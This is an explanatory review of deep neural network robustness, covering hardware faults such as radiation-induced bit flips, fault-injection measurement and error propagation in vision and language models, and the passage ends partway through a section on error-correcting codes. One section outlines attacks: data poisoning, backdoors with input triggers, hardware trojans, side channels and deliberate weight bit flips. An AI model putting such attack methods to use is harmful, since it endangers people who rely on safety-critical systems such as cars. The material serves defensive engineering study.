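# Robustness and Reliability of Deep Neural Networks: Hardware Faults, Adversarial Inputs and Their Joint Engineering

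## What the combined problem is and what its literature covers

A deep neural network (DNN) is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units, with numerical settings learned from data. DNNs recognise objects in camera images and transcribe speech, and engineers have built them into cars and medical devices, where a wrong answer can kill. The engineering study of robustness deals with cases in which a network gets an input wrong that it ordinarily gets right, because its hardware miscomputed or because someone altered the input or the numbers in its memory. It does not cover the many wrong answers that occur because the network never learned the task well enough.

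Suppose a car's camera network reads a stop sign as "speed limit 45". A particle from cosmic radiation may have struck a memory chip and flipped one bit of a stored number. Or someone may have tampered with the sign. In 2017 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put small black and white stickers on stop signs, and *Robust AI*, a chapter of the online engineering textbook MLSysBook, reports that standard classifiers mistook most of the altered signs for speed limit signs. Or an attacker running code on the car's computer may have flipped a stored bit on purpose.

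In each case, the rest of the car's software receives the same output, a label and a confidence score, and nothing crashes or raises an alarm. An investigator could find the stickers in a photograph, or find the flipped bit by comparing the network with a clean copy. But the comparison would not show whether the particle or the attacker flipped the bit, because both leave the same change.

### How a network computes and stores its numbers

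Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The result, called an activation, goes to the next layer. The network keeps its weights in memory and reuses them for every input, but it computes new activations each time. A wrong weight can therefore make every output wrong until the correct value is reloaded, whereas a wrong activation affects only the current input.

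Training sets the network's weights. The network makes a prediction for an example (the forward pass), a loss function scores how wrong the prediction was, and a backward pass adjusts the weights to reduce that score. One run through all the examples is an epoch, and training takes many. Inference means running the trained network on new inputs. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement for cars and wearable devices, in which training happens on rented cloud servers, often a third party's, and inference happens on the device. Different people can therefore interfere at each stage.

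The effect of a flipped bit depends on the number format. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and 23 hold the fraction. Flipping the sign bit of the weight 0.5 gives −0.5, while flipping its top exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping its lowest fraction bit changes it by roughly one part in eight million. Quantization instead stores each weight as a small integer, for instance from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 1/128, the integer 64 stands for 0.5. Flipping its top bit gives −64, which stands for −0.5, and no single flip in an integer can change its weight by more than 1. A flip in the shared scale, however, changes every weight that uses it.

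Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. Shafique and colleagues describe how radiation causes a soft error. A particle deposits charge in the chip, and if the charge exceeds a threshold, a memory cell changes state. The particle strike is the fault. The flipped bit is an error, and so is every wrong activation that follows from it. A failure occurs only if the final answer changes. Many errors do not cause a failure. If the correct sum and the wrong sum are both negative, a ReLU turns both into zero, and a classifier's label changes only if a different final score becomes the largest.

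### Accident, attack and the cases between them

Shafique and colleagues define robustness as a property that determines "the integrity of the network under varying operating conditions", together with the accuracy of its outputs when the input or the network has changed. They divide it into security, which involves an attacker, and reliability, which does not. A network is secure if an attacker cannot steal information from it, tie up its resources, modify its parameters or feed it an incorrect input. It is reliable if changes in its surroundings, during fabrication or in use, do not alter its output, parameters or behaviour.

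Taken literally, the reliability half is too strict. One flipped bit changes the parameters, so a network would count as unreliable even if all its outputs stayed correct. A more usable standard is correct behaviour despite accidental disturbance. The security half goes beyond correct behaviour because it includes theft, and a rival can copy a network's weights without affecting its outputs.

The same survey also gives the two halves in symbols. Let $f$ be the network, $x$ the input, $EN$ the noise of the physical environment and $\delta x$ the attacker's addition, with a small bound $\epsilon$ on its size. An attack succeeds when

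$$f(x) \neq f(x + \delta x + EN), \qquad \delta x \leq \epsilon,$$

and an environmental failure occurs when $f(x) \neq f(x + EN)$. The two conditions differ by the attacker's term and nothing else.

Some disturbances can arise in normal operation or be caused by an attacker. Engineers lower a chip's supply voltage to save energy and may accept some wrong bits in return. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) treats both random bit errors and errors that an attacker selects. *SoK* (2024), a survey of threats to AI systems, cites an attack that uses voltage noise to disturb inference on a reconfigurable chip shared by several customers. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) cites malicious circuits that rely on the ageing of transistors. Shafique and colleagues call Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips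 bits in adjacent rows, a security vulnerability, but their survey includes it among the hardware faults in the part on reliability.

Knowing that an attacker caused a fault reveals rather little about what physically went wrong, but it greatly changes the odds of serious damage. Radiation hits bits regardless of their importance, so an engineer can estimate the risk by averaging over many random flips. An attacker instead looks for the few bits that do the most damage. A defence that performs well on average may be useless against that search, so anyone measuring robustness has to specify whether they tested random or targeted faults.

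### The joint surveys

Research on faulty hardware and research on hostile inputs developed in different communities. Hanif, Khalid and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to combine them in *Robust Machine Learning Systems: Reliability and Security for Deep Neural Networks*, a four-page paper at an IEEE symposium on on-line testing. The next year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) presented *Building Robust Machine Learning Systems* at the Design Automation Conference, a main venue for chip designers. They named reliability and security as two key requirements for networks in safety-critical uses such as autonomous vehicles. Members of both teams then wrote a longer book chapter together, *Robust Computing for Machine Learning-Based Systems*.

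The full survey by Shafique and colleagues appeared in *IEEE Design & Test* in 2020. It covers attacks, hardware faults, their countermeasures, and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network over a whole range of inputs. Onur Mutlu, who co-wrote the survey, had also co-written the 2014 paper that exposed Rowhammer, which may explain why the survey covers it.

Dave, Marchisio and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Agile Design Methodology for Efficient, Reliable, and Secure ML Systems*, moved from listing threats to proposing a design method that addresses them. They objected that engineers design a chip for speed and energy and add protection afterwards. In their method, the designer first trains the network with defences against attack, then searches over chip designs with reliability and security among the criteria, then restricts activations to plausible ranges,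 and finally monitors the system as it runs. The paper outlines the method but does not report a complete system built this way and tested against all the threats it lists.

Muhammad Shafique co-wrote all four of these papers and Muhammad Abdullah Hanif co-wrote three, so the papers' agreement on how to divide the subject is weak evidence that the division is natural. A doctoral dissertation in computer security, Hong's *Building Secure and Reliable Deep Learning Systems from a Systems Security Perspective* (2021), offers some independent support. Hong objects that most earlier work on worst-case behaviour treats networks as "an isolated mathematical concept".

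The textbook has the broadest scope. The three parts of its robustness chapter cover faults in the underlying system, attacks through inputs or training data, and changes in the environment that make old training data a poor guide. The chapter also covers software bugs, which the joint surveys leave out, while theft and other security issues have a separate chapter, *Security & Privacy*. The book now includes a volume on large installations, Harvard University's *Machine Learning Systems at Scale* (2027), due from the MIT Press. The final part of that volume covers robustness alongside security and sustainability.

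The MLSysBook chapter is more reliable on scope than on quantities. It gives a memory error rate of one per 10¹⁷ bits and an estimate of 80 flipped bits from reading a one-terabyte file. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so that rate implies about 0.00008 flips, a million times fewer. Elsewhere it describes an attack on a ten-class image dataset that cuts accuracy on one class from 92% to 11% and overall accuracy by 2–4%. If the classes are equal in size, the drop in that class alone would lower overall accuracy by about 8 points.

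The table compares the three longer works and gives the point at which each threat enters a system's life.

| Threat | When it enters | Shafique and colleagues | Dave and colleagues | MLSysBook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft errors | In use, and during training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ageing | Gradually, in use | Yes | Yes | Yes, as wear-out |
| Manufacturing variation | Chip fabrication | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly as defects |
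| Adversarial inputs | Inference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoned data | Training, or later if the system keeps learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoors | Training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware trojans | Chip design or manufacture | Yes | Yes | Left to the security chapter |
| Side channels | Inference | Yes | Yes | Left to the security chapter |
| Model theft | Inference | Yes | Yes | Left to the security chapter |
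| Software faults | Programming, at any stage | No | No | Yes |
| Changed environments | In use | Yes, as fog, lighting and camera angle | No | Yes, as drift in the data |

### Threats that enter through training, manufacture or leakage

The attacks closest to hardware faults are adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err, and deliberate bit flips in stored weights. The surveys also cover five other attacks.

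Poisoning is the corruption of training data. An attacker may change labels, alter examples or add invented ones. The damage is hard to spot because the network learns the wrong pattern just as it would learn a correct one. Systems that keep learning after deployment remain exposed, since an attacker could also corrupt any new batch of data.

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training, usually by poisoning the data. The network behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input, such as a particular sticker on a sign, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Shafique and colleagues attribute backdoors to dormant neurons, whose weights are too small to affect ordinary outputs, leaving the network room to learn additional behavior. Removing those neurons helps, but an attacker can defeat this defense by training the backdoor into neurons the network needs.

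Hardware trojans are malicious circuits added to a chip, typically at an outside factory. They are small and can lie dormant. Dave and colleagues describe one in the weight memory that acts only when the network receives a specially crafted input pattern. Comparing the chip with a trusted reference design would expose a trojan, but often no such reference exists.

A side channel is information that hardware leaks as it works, through power consumption, running time or electromagnetic emissions. Running time can help an attacker infer the number of layers, and power traces taken near the network's input can reveal the image it is processing. The weights can also leak, and *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 demonstration of this on the graphics processors of edge devices. Running operations in a random order makes the signals harder to read.

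Model theft means copying a network's parameters or behaviour without permission, either through side channels or by sending the network many queries and training a substitute on its outputs. A related attack recovers the network's training data. Theft matters for robustness because, although it does not itself cause errors in the original network, it gives the attacker a private copy on which to test altered inputs.

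### Small devices and data centres

Most of the joint literature focuses on small devices. Shafique and colleagues place training in the cloud and discuss hardware reliability chiefly for devices at the edge, meaning close to the sensors, where heat, altitude and tight power limits make errors more likely and protection harder to provide. They note, however, that Tesla's driving computer carries two chips so that it can tolerate a fault in one. Dave and colleagues write for designers of specialised accelerators for cars, robots and always-on health monitors. An attacker may also be able to reach an edge device physically, which matters for side-channel attacks and voltage tampering.

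Protection is easier to provide in data centres, but the number of machines makes failures frequent. An accelerator that fails on average once in 50,000 hours would run for nearly six years between failures. By MLSysBook's calculation, a cluster of 1,000 of them should expect a failure every 50 hours, and a training run may last weeks. A separate literature covers such clusters, including work by Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues on the reliability of AI supercomputer clusters. The older surveys contain little about hardware that miscomputes during training, so they are a poor guide to very large models, which are trained on such hardware.

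### Why study accidents and attacks together

The case for studying hardware faults and adversarial inputs together rests on three claims, about mathematics, resources and side effects. Each can be tested by measurement, and one may be false even if the others are true.

Mathematically, every disturbance can be treated as a perturbation of the network $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ the weights. An altered input gives $f(x + \delta; w)$ and wrong stored bits give $f(x; w + \Delta)$. In both cases the engineer wants to know how much the output changes. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) treats adversarial inputs as another kind of fault to tolerate. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) points out that some older fault-tolerance methods train the network in much the same way as adversarial training, which uses attacked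 inputs.

Hardware faults and adversarial inputs may be only superficially alike. An adversarial input typically makes tiny changes to many pixels, whereas a flipped exponent bit makes one enormous change to a single weight, which is then used for every later input. The 2018 paper concedes that modern networks may tolerate some internal faults while still failing on adversarial inputs.

Protection against hardware faults and defences against attacks can compete for the same resources. Running a computation three times and taking a vote protects against many faults but roughly triples the work, which leaves a battery-powered device less energy for filtering inputs or watching for intruders. Dave and colleagues say it remains unclear how to fit security techniques into one framework with resilience, latency and energy. Adversarial training competes less for these resources than defences that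 operate during inference, because most of its extra computation happens before the device ships.

The literature also claims that defences interact. Dave and colleagues give a favourable example, in which circuits that detect timing errors in low-voltage chips also detect those caused by ageing. Both kinds of error are accidental, however, and the harder test is whether protection carries over between accidents and attacks. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (Duddu and Pillai, 2019) and *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) both report that training against hostile inputs made networks less tolerant of hardware faults. The 2026 experiment used a three-layer network for classifying handwritten digits, which is much simpler than the networks used to recognise road signs.

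## How a hardware fault changes a network's output

Most hardware faults don't change a network's output. Some flip a bit that no later step reads, and others change a number that a later layer discards. The faults that do change the output usually turn a small number into a very large one, or occur in one of the few places where even a modest error has a large effect.

### From a physical cause to a wrong bit

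*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) identifies radiation as the dominant source of errors in commercial chips. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) lists the forms it takes at ground level: fast neutrons from cosmic rays striking silicon, slow neutrons reacting with boron in the chip, and alpha particles from radioactive traces in the chip's materials. A strike on a memory cell can flip the stored bit. In a logic circuit, a strike causes a brief spike of current, which matters only if a storage element captures it. Neither effect damages the circuit, so the fault is transient.

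Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite a probability of 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ per nanosecond that terrestrial neutrons flip a given bit of SRAM, the fast memory on a chip. The network they studied has 31 million parameters of 32 bits each. In unprotected SRAM it would suffer a flip about every nine days at that rate. (The paper also quotes a 10% monthly chance of a flip for a network of more than ten million parameters, which is too low to fit.)

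As a chip ages over years of use, its transistors switch more slowly and currents wear away the metal wires between them. A slowed circuit may finish a calculation after the clock tick, so the next stage reads an old or incomplete value. These timing errors come and go with temperature and workload at first, but they can become permanent. Other faults are present from the start, because manufacturing variation makes some circuits slower and a defect can leave a wire stuck at 0 or 1. A supply voltage that is too low also slows the logic and makes memory cells unreliable.

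A stuck bit does no harm when the correct value matches it. But the fault persists, so it can corrupt any computation that passes through the faulty circuit.

### What one wrong bit does to a number

Many AI chips compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If the exponent bits spell the integer $E$ and the fraction bits the fraction $f$, the number is

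$$w = (-1)^s \times (1 + f) \times 2^{E-127}.$$

Exponent bit $j$, counting from 0 at the low end, contributes $2^j$ to $E$. Flipping it therefore changes $E$ by $2^j$ and scales the number accordingly. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, give the rule:

$$\frac{|w'|}{|w|} = \begin{cases} 2^{2^j} & \text{if the bit was 0} \\ 2^{-2^j} & \text{if the bit was 1} \end{cases}$$

It holds when both numbers are finite, with a small correction when the new exponent field is all zeros, because the format encodes the numbers closest to zero differently. An exponent field of all ones encodes infinity if the fraction is zero, and otherwise NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result.

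| Original value | Exponent bits | Bit flipped | New exponent bits | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 01111110 | 7 (top) | 11111110 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 0.5 | 01111110 | 6 | 00111110 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 01111110 | 0 | 01111111 | 1.0 |
| 3.0 | 10000000 | 7 (top) | 00000000 | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| 1.0 | 01111111 | 7 (top) | 11111111 | Infinity |
| 1.5 | 01111111 | 7 (top) | 11111111 | NaN |

The top exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, and most trained weights are much smaller than that, so the same bit is dangerous in almost every weight. Most of the other exponent bits of a typical weight are already 1. Flipping one of those to 0 shrinks the weight towards zero, which only removes one term from a sum of hundreds or thousands.

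There are exceptions, depending on which exponent bits are already 1. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found a bias (a learned constant that a layer adds to its sums) of about 0.107 whose exponent had a single 0 among its lower seven bits. Flipping that bit multiplied the bias by 16, to 1.7. In one layer of a compressed version of the network, some parameters were between 2 and 3. In that layer, flips in the top exponent bit caused fewer errors than elsewhere, while flips in the next few bits caused more.

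The older 16-bit format, float16, has only five exponent bits. Its top exponent flip multiplies by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and turns 0.5 into 32,768. That is bad enough, though far from 10³⁸. An 8-bit integer weight can move by at most 128 steps of its scale. Designers commonly choose the scale so that the largest weight in a group maps to 127, so the worst error is about as large as that weight. (The running sum of many products usually sits in a wider register, where a flip can do more.)

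Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured how well language models recovered from bit flips in each number format. Models recovered best with integers, then float16, then the 32-bit format, and worst with bfloat16. The 32-bit format has the same eight exponent bits as bfloat16, but they make up a quarter of its bits instead of half, so a random flip is less likely to hit an exponent bit.

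### How later layers damp or amplify the error

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested a network that labels every pixel of a road scene as road, sky, vegetation and so on. Its last layer computes a score for each of six classes and adds a bias to each. The activations run from about −7 to 12 and the biases are all smaller than 1, so flipping a bias's sign bit rarely changes which class scores highest. Flipping the top exponent bit makes the bias's class score highest at every pixel if the bias is positive, and at none if it is negative. The researchers used the signs of the biases and the share of pixels in each class to predict that these exponent flips would change the labels of 37% of pixels on average, and in the experiment they changed 34%. The predictions for individual biases ranged from 0% to 84%.

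An error that starts deeper inside a network passes through more operations before it reaches the output, some of which can mask it. A ReLU sets a huge negative number to zero but leaves a huge positive one unchanged. In the same road-scene network, the error rate for flipped biases was higher in layers with a larger share of positive biases, as this asymmetry predicts. A corrupted weight also has no effect when the activation it multiplies is zero, unless the weight has become infinite or NaN, since zero times either is NaN.

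Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, has the same asymmetry. It discards a value that is wrongly small but always selects one that is wrongly huge. In *Special Session*, a survey of fault-tolerant deep learning, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) attribute networks' natural tolerance mainly to activation functions, pooling and outputs that depend only on a ranking. They also warn that accuracy varies substantially with where the faults occur, so a network that has tolerated most faults may not tolerate the next one.

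Normalization can shrink or enlarge an error. Batch normalization, common in vision networks, rescales activations using averages and variances saved from training, so it does not adjust when a fault makes the current values abnormal. In the road-scene network, the saved variances were usually well below 1, so dividing by their square roots enlarged the error and often pushed it to infinity. The learned scale factors in these layers were the most sensitive parameters because many lay between 1 and 2, where a single bit flip can produce NaN.

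Layer normalization, which language models use, computes the mean and variance from the current activations. If a fault raises one of 1,000 activations to a million, the layer rescales it to about 32 and the other 999 to nearly identical values close to zero. This limits the size of the faulty value but also removes most of the information in the other activations.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, measured how often a disturbed component led to a wrong output in six language models. The rate was generally under 2% for layer normalization and 3–6% for the other main parts of each block. It was highest for the output layer, where it exceeded 18% in one model. That layer turns the final activations into scores for each possible next word, so no later layer can dampen its errors.

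Most language models are Transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block contains an attention step, which sets how much each word draws on the others, and a feed-forward step, which processes each word separately. Attention compares two sets of activations, called queries and keys, and passes the resulting scores through softmax, which turns any finite scores into positive shares that add up to 1. A corrupted score can therefore direct attention to the wrong word, but it cannot make any share exceed 1. Xia and colleagues, who studied errors during training, found that softmax and the addition after it strongly damped errors in queries and keys, while errors in the feed-forward step and in the values that attention averages remained visible.

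The addition after each step is a residual connection, which adds the step's output to its input. If the step makes a modest error, the connection still carries the earlier results forward intact alongside it. But it can also carry a large error directly to later steps. The road-scene network has similar shortcuts from its early layers to its late ones, and Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues attribute the greater damage from faulty weights in the early layers to these shortcuts.

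Researchers disagree about which layers of a language model need the most protection. Huang and colleagues disturbed activations in each block of Microsoft's 32-block Phi-3.5-mini while it produced the first word of its answer. On a set of science questions, accuracy stayed between 81.3% and 82.2% for the first 29 blocks and fell to about 80.3% for the last three. They reason that early errors pass through more layers that can correct them. Chai and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Llama3.2-3B, where the error rate was near 30% for the first layer and far lower for the middle and later layers. However, Huang and colleagues counted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, while Chai and colleagues counted any change in the generated text. Given the conflicting patterns and the small drop in the Phi experiment, depth alone is a poor basis for choosing which layers to protect.

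The difference was clearer within the last block, where Huang and colleagues found that errors did the most damage in the layer that compresses the feed-forward step's long list of activations back to the normal length, and the least in the layer that expands it. They argue that expansion spreads an error thinly, while compression concentrates it. The compressing layer's position may also matter, because its output goes straight into the residual sum.

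A fault does more harm when the network reuses the faulty value. A vision network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and a language model applies its weights again for every word. Huang and colleagues report that, on a code-writing test, a flipped activation early in the run lowered average accuracy from 42.4% to 40.2%, and a flipped weight lowered it to 38.2%. The flipped weight did more harm because it stayed wrong for every later word.

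A fault in a shared circuit can also corrupt many computations. GPUs, the graphics processors that run most large networks, execute threads in groups of 32, and a single fault in the scheduler can corrupt the whole group. In Google's TPU, a network's layers run one after another on the same grid of 256 × 256 units that multiply and add, so a permanent fault in one unit can affect every layer. In simulations of such a grid, four faulty units out of 65,536 cut accuracy on a speech recognition task from 74% to 40%, and 16 cut it to almost zero.

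### How researchers measure the effects

Waiting for natural faults would take too long, so researchers use fault injection, which means introducing errors deliberately and comparing each run with a fault-free one. Chai and colleagues sort the outcomes into three groups. A masked fault leaves the output unchanged. A silent data corruption produces a wrong output without warning. A detected unrecoverable error crashes the program. For object detection, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues divide silent corruptions into tolerable ones, which change some output numbers but not the detected objects, and critical ones, which change the detected objects.

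| Method | Where the error enters | What it can represent | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software injection | Weights or activations in the network's own code | Any chosen bit, layer or value, over many trials | Faults in scheduling or memory addresses, and how often faults occur |
| Instruction-level injection | Registers that the program uses on a real processor | Wrong addresses, crashes and the chip's optimised routines | Circuits that no instruction can reach, such as memory buffers |
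| Circuit-level simulation | Parts of a detailed model of the chip | How one fault spreads to several results | Large networks, because it is too slow, and chips with secret designs |
| Particle beam | The whole physical chip | A realistic mix of radiation faults and their rate | The place where each fault began, and faults from ageing |

Which method a team can use depends largely on speed. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues estimate that simulating the circuits for one configuration of their matrix multiplication test would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years.

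Software injection is quick, but even so nobody can try every bit of a large network with every input. Statistical fault injection tests a random sample instead. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues use the standard formula for the number of injections $n$:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2 \, \dfrac{N-1}{t^2 \, p(1-p)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible faults, $e$ the acceptable margin of error, $t$ a constant for the confidence level (1.96 for 95%) and $p$ the expected share of faults that cause a failure. If $p$ is unknown, 0.5 is the cautious choice because it gives the largest sample. With a margin of 2.5 percentage points and 95% confidence, $n$ is about 1,537 for any large layer, whether it has a million possible faults or a billion. The study rounded this up to 1,550 per set of parameters, or 155,000 in all. For the six biases of the last layer, which have 192 bits in total, the formula gives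 a sample of 171.

A margin of 2.5 points is too wide to distinguish a rare failure rate, such as 0.1%, from zero. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points requires about 960,000 trials if $p$ stays at 0.5. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

Better sampling can reduce the number of fault injections needed. Flipping the same bit can be harmless for one activation and disastrous for another in the same layer, depending on the original value. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the values in each layer into ranges that respond alike to a given flip. It gives each range a number of injections proportional to $W\sqrt{r(1-r)}$, where $W$ is how often values fall in the range and $r$ is a risk score between 0 and 1, so ranges where the outcome is almost certain get few injections. Compared with an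 earlier statistical method, this cut the number of injections by an average factor of 45 for activations and 11 for weights. *TreeFI* uses single-bit flips because they are standard and easy to compare, and leaves open whether real faults resemble them.

Beam tests suggest that many hardware faults do not change a network's output. Researchers place a working chip in a beam of neutrons with roughly the same mix of energies as those in the atmosphere. The beam at the ChipIR facility in Britain delivers about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per hour at sea level, so a chip in the beam receives neutrons almost a billion times faster. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) gives the calculation. Researchers divide the number of errors by the neutrons received per square centimetre to get the chip's cross-section,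 which measures how large a target it is. They multiply the cross-section by the natural neutron flux to get the error rate in ordinary use. A chip that made 100 errors in 24 hours in the beam would make about four in a billion hours at sea level.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed GPUs to radiation while they ran several vision networks and matrix multiplication, the operation behind most layers. They kept errors below one per 1,000 runs so that two strikes would rarely hit the same run. Most silent errors in matrix multiplication still affected several outputs at once, often in a line or a rectangular block, but in their instruction-level tests a single flipped bit always corrupted exactly one output.

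They then injected other kinds of error into YOLOv3, an object detector. Replacing a result with a random value, in one thread or in all 32 threads of a group, caused many more critical errors than flipping a bit. Replacing all 32 results with zero did comparatively little harm, which fits the arithmetic of shrinking weights. A mix of all the error types produced critical errors 8.66 times as often as single flips in 32-bit arithmetic and 3.53 times as often in 16-bit. The mix came close to the beam results, but the team injected errors only on images that had already produced critical errors in the beam, which makes the agreement less impressive. They used the same images for every error type, however, and the comparison suggests that studies using only single flips can badly underestimate the danger.

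### From early accelerators to language models

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, injected faults into networks running on specialised chips. They concluded that a network's resilience depends on the data type, the values, the reuse of data and the types of layer. Most such studies at the time concerned vision networks. Later studies have mostly confirmed that these factors matter and have measured their effects. Ares, a software tool for fault injection, appeared in 2018, and Bires and colleagues still list it among the few frameworks for such tests.

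The effect of a fault on an ordinary classifier depends heavily on the type of fault. In *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022) gave a standard image classifier the blocks and lines of wrong values that beam tests had revealed, and more than 37% of its predictions went wrong. Single bit flips introduced during training had little effect on the network.

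Compression has a mixed effect on reliability. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues removed 99% of their network's parameters with almost no loss of accuracy, but the remaining ones became more sensitive to bit flips. Many weights in the original network hardly mattered, so errors in them had little effect. However, the smaller network may still fail less often, because its parameters take up about a hundredth as much memory for particles to strike.

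Huang and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments on language models, flipping one bit per trial across three open models and 13 tasks. Averaged over the models, the flips reduced accuracy by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 on tasks that require the model to write an answer. On multiple-choice questions, faults that struck an activation did the most damage during the first word of the answer. Faults after that word had little effect because the first word was the answer.

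They also compared Phi-3.5-mini with a larger relative built as a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each word. The larger model resisted flipped weights better because 70–80% of its experts were idle, and faults in those had no effect. Its weak point is the router that chooses the experts. A single error there can send a word to the wrong experts, but the router holds less than 0.1% of the parameters.

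Chai and colleagues studied faults at the level of machine instructions and found that many crash the program, an effect that software injection misses. On average, one flipped bit led to a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing either result, eight would do so in 85.9% of runs, so there is little sign that the faults compound or cancel one another.

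Faults in integer instructions often crashed the program, whichever bit was wrong, because these instructions mostly compute memory addresses. Silent errors came largely from the top exponent bit. Flipping it silently changed the output in about 24% of runs on GPT2 and Llama3.2, compared with under 1% for low-order bits. In one traced case, the flip multiplied a value of about 0.2 by 2¹²⁸, the factor the formula gives, to produce 6.8 × 10³⁷.

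A program that keeps running after such an error may produce obvious nonsense. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes how infinities and NaNs spread through the attention and feed-forward steps and lead to incoherent text, drifting meaning or a sudden stop. A user would notice most of these failures, but a fluent wrong answer is harder to catch.

### Why average accuracy hides rare collapses

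Suppose two networks each score 80% without faults. In the first, every fault lowers the score by four percentage points. In the second, 95 faults in 100 have no effect and the other five reduce the score to zero. Both networks average 76% under faults, so the average does not distinguish them, even though an engineer might accept the first and reject the second.

The results of Huang and colleagues look more like the second case. When Phi-3.5-mini answered yes/no questions, flipping a random bit in an activation while the model read the question lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 82.7%. When the researchers chose the bit, flipping the top exponent bit lowered accuracy to 62.8%, while flipping any other bit left it above 80%. A loss of 21.2 points at one of 16 bit positions lowers the average by 1.3 points, which equals the entire loss from random flips.

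Integer weights can fail in a similar way, even though they have no exponent. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested OPT-125M, a small language model, with 8-bit weights and a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, so each bit had a 0.03% chance of being wrong. Each of the 500 trials used a random pattern of errors and measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 100 is as bad as guessing among 100 equally likely words. Perplexity stayed close to the model's normal level in most trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 trials (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

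To find the cause, the researchers narrowed the flipped bits in some of the failed trials down to single bits, and confirmed that one such bit could ruin the model by itself. In the traced cases, the faulty weights all multiplied the same activation, number 706 in its layer. Its value reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error $\Delta W$ in a weight changes the output by $x\,\Delta W$, where $x$ is the activation, so the same flip changed the output at least 30 times as much there as it would have in most other places. The bound on an integer weight's error limits $\Delta W$ but not $x$.

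Larger models can collapse too. Liu and Chen ran 1,000 trials on each of four other models at the same error rate. Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, failed in 3.4% of trials and reached a perplexity of 32,500. Llama-2-7B, which is similar in size, failed once. A test of 100 trials would have had a 90% chance of missing that failure.

This experiment uses an error rate far higher than radiation would cause, flipping about 200,000 bits of OPT-125M in every trial and more than 15 million of Qwen2.5-7B. The failure rates still give a rough estimate of how many bits are critical. If each collapse comes from one critical bit acting alone, and a model has $K$ such bits, the chance of hitting at least one is $1 - (1 - 0.0003)^K$. A failure rate of 5.2% then implies about 180 critical bits in OPT-125M, out of about 680 million, and 3.4% implies about 115 in Qwen2.5-7B, out of 52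 billion. Liu and Chen verified the single-bit assumption only for the cases they traced, so these estimates could be far off.

Dangerous bits are far more common in a 16-bit floating-point model, where one bit in every 16 is a top exponent bit, than in OPT-125M with 8-bit weights, where perhaps one in four million is critical. A single random flip in the 8-bit model will almost certainly not hit a critical bit.

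## Detecting and correcting errors while a network runs

Most hardware errors are harmless, but a few are disastrous, so a running network needs a way to detect the harmful ones or limit their size. Engineers can check the stored bits or the arithmetic, or they can limit the values that a layer passes on. These methods all use extra memory, time or energy, which may be scarce. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, cite an estimate that a self-driving car must process each camera frame within 33 milliseconds. Their example object detector needs 25.5 milliseconds, so protection can add at most about 30% to its running time.

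### Codes that repair memory

Error-correcting codes (ECC) protect stored bits. The common version, SECDED (single error correction, double error detection), adds eight check bits to every 64-bit word. Seven of them record the parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) of seven overlapping groups of bits. A single flip changes the parity of a combination of groups that identifies its position, so the memory can flip the bit back. The eighth check bit records the parity of the whole word. Two flips change the parity of some groups but not of the whole word, so the memory can report an error but cannot correct it. Three flips can look the same as one, and the memory may then flip a correct bit.

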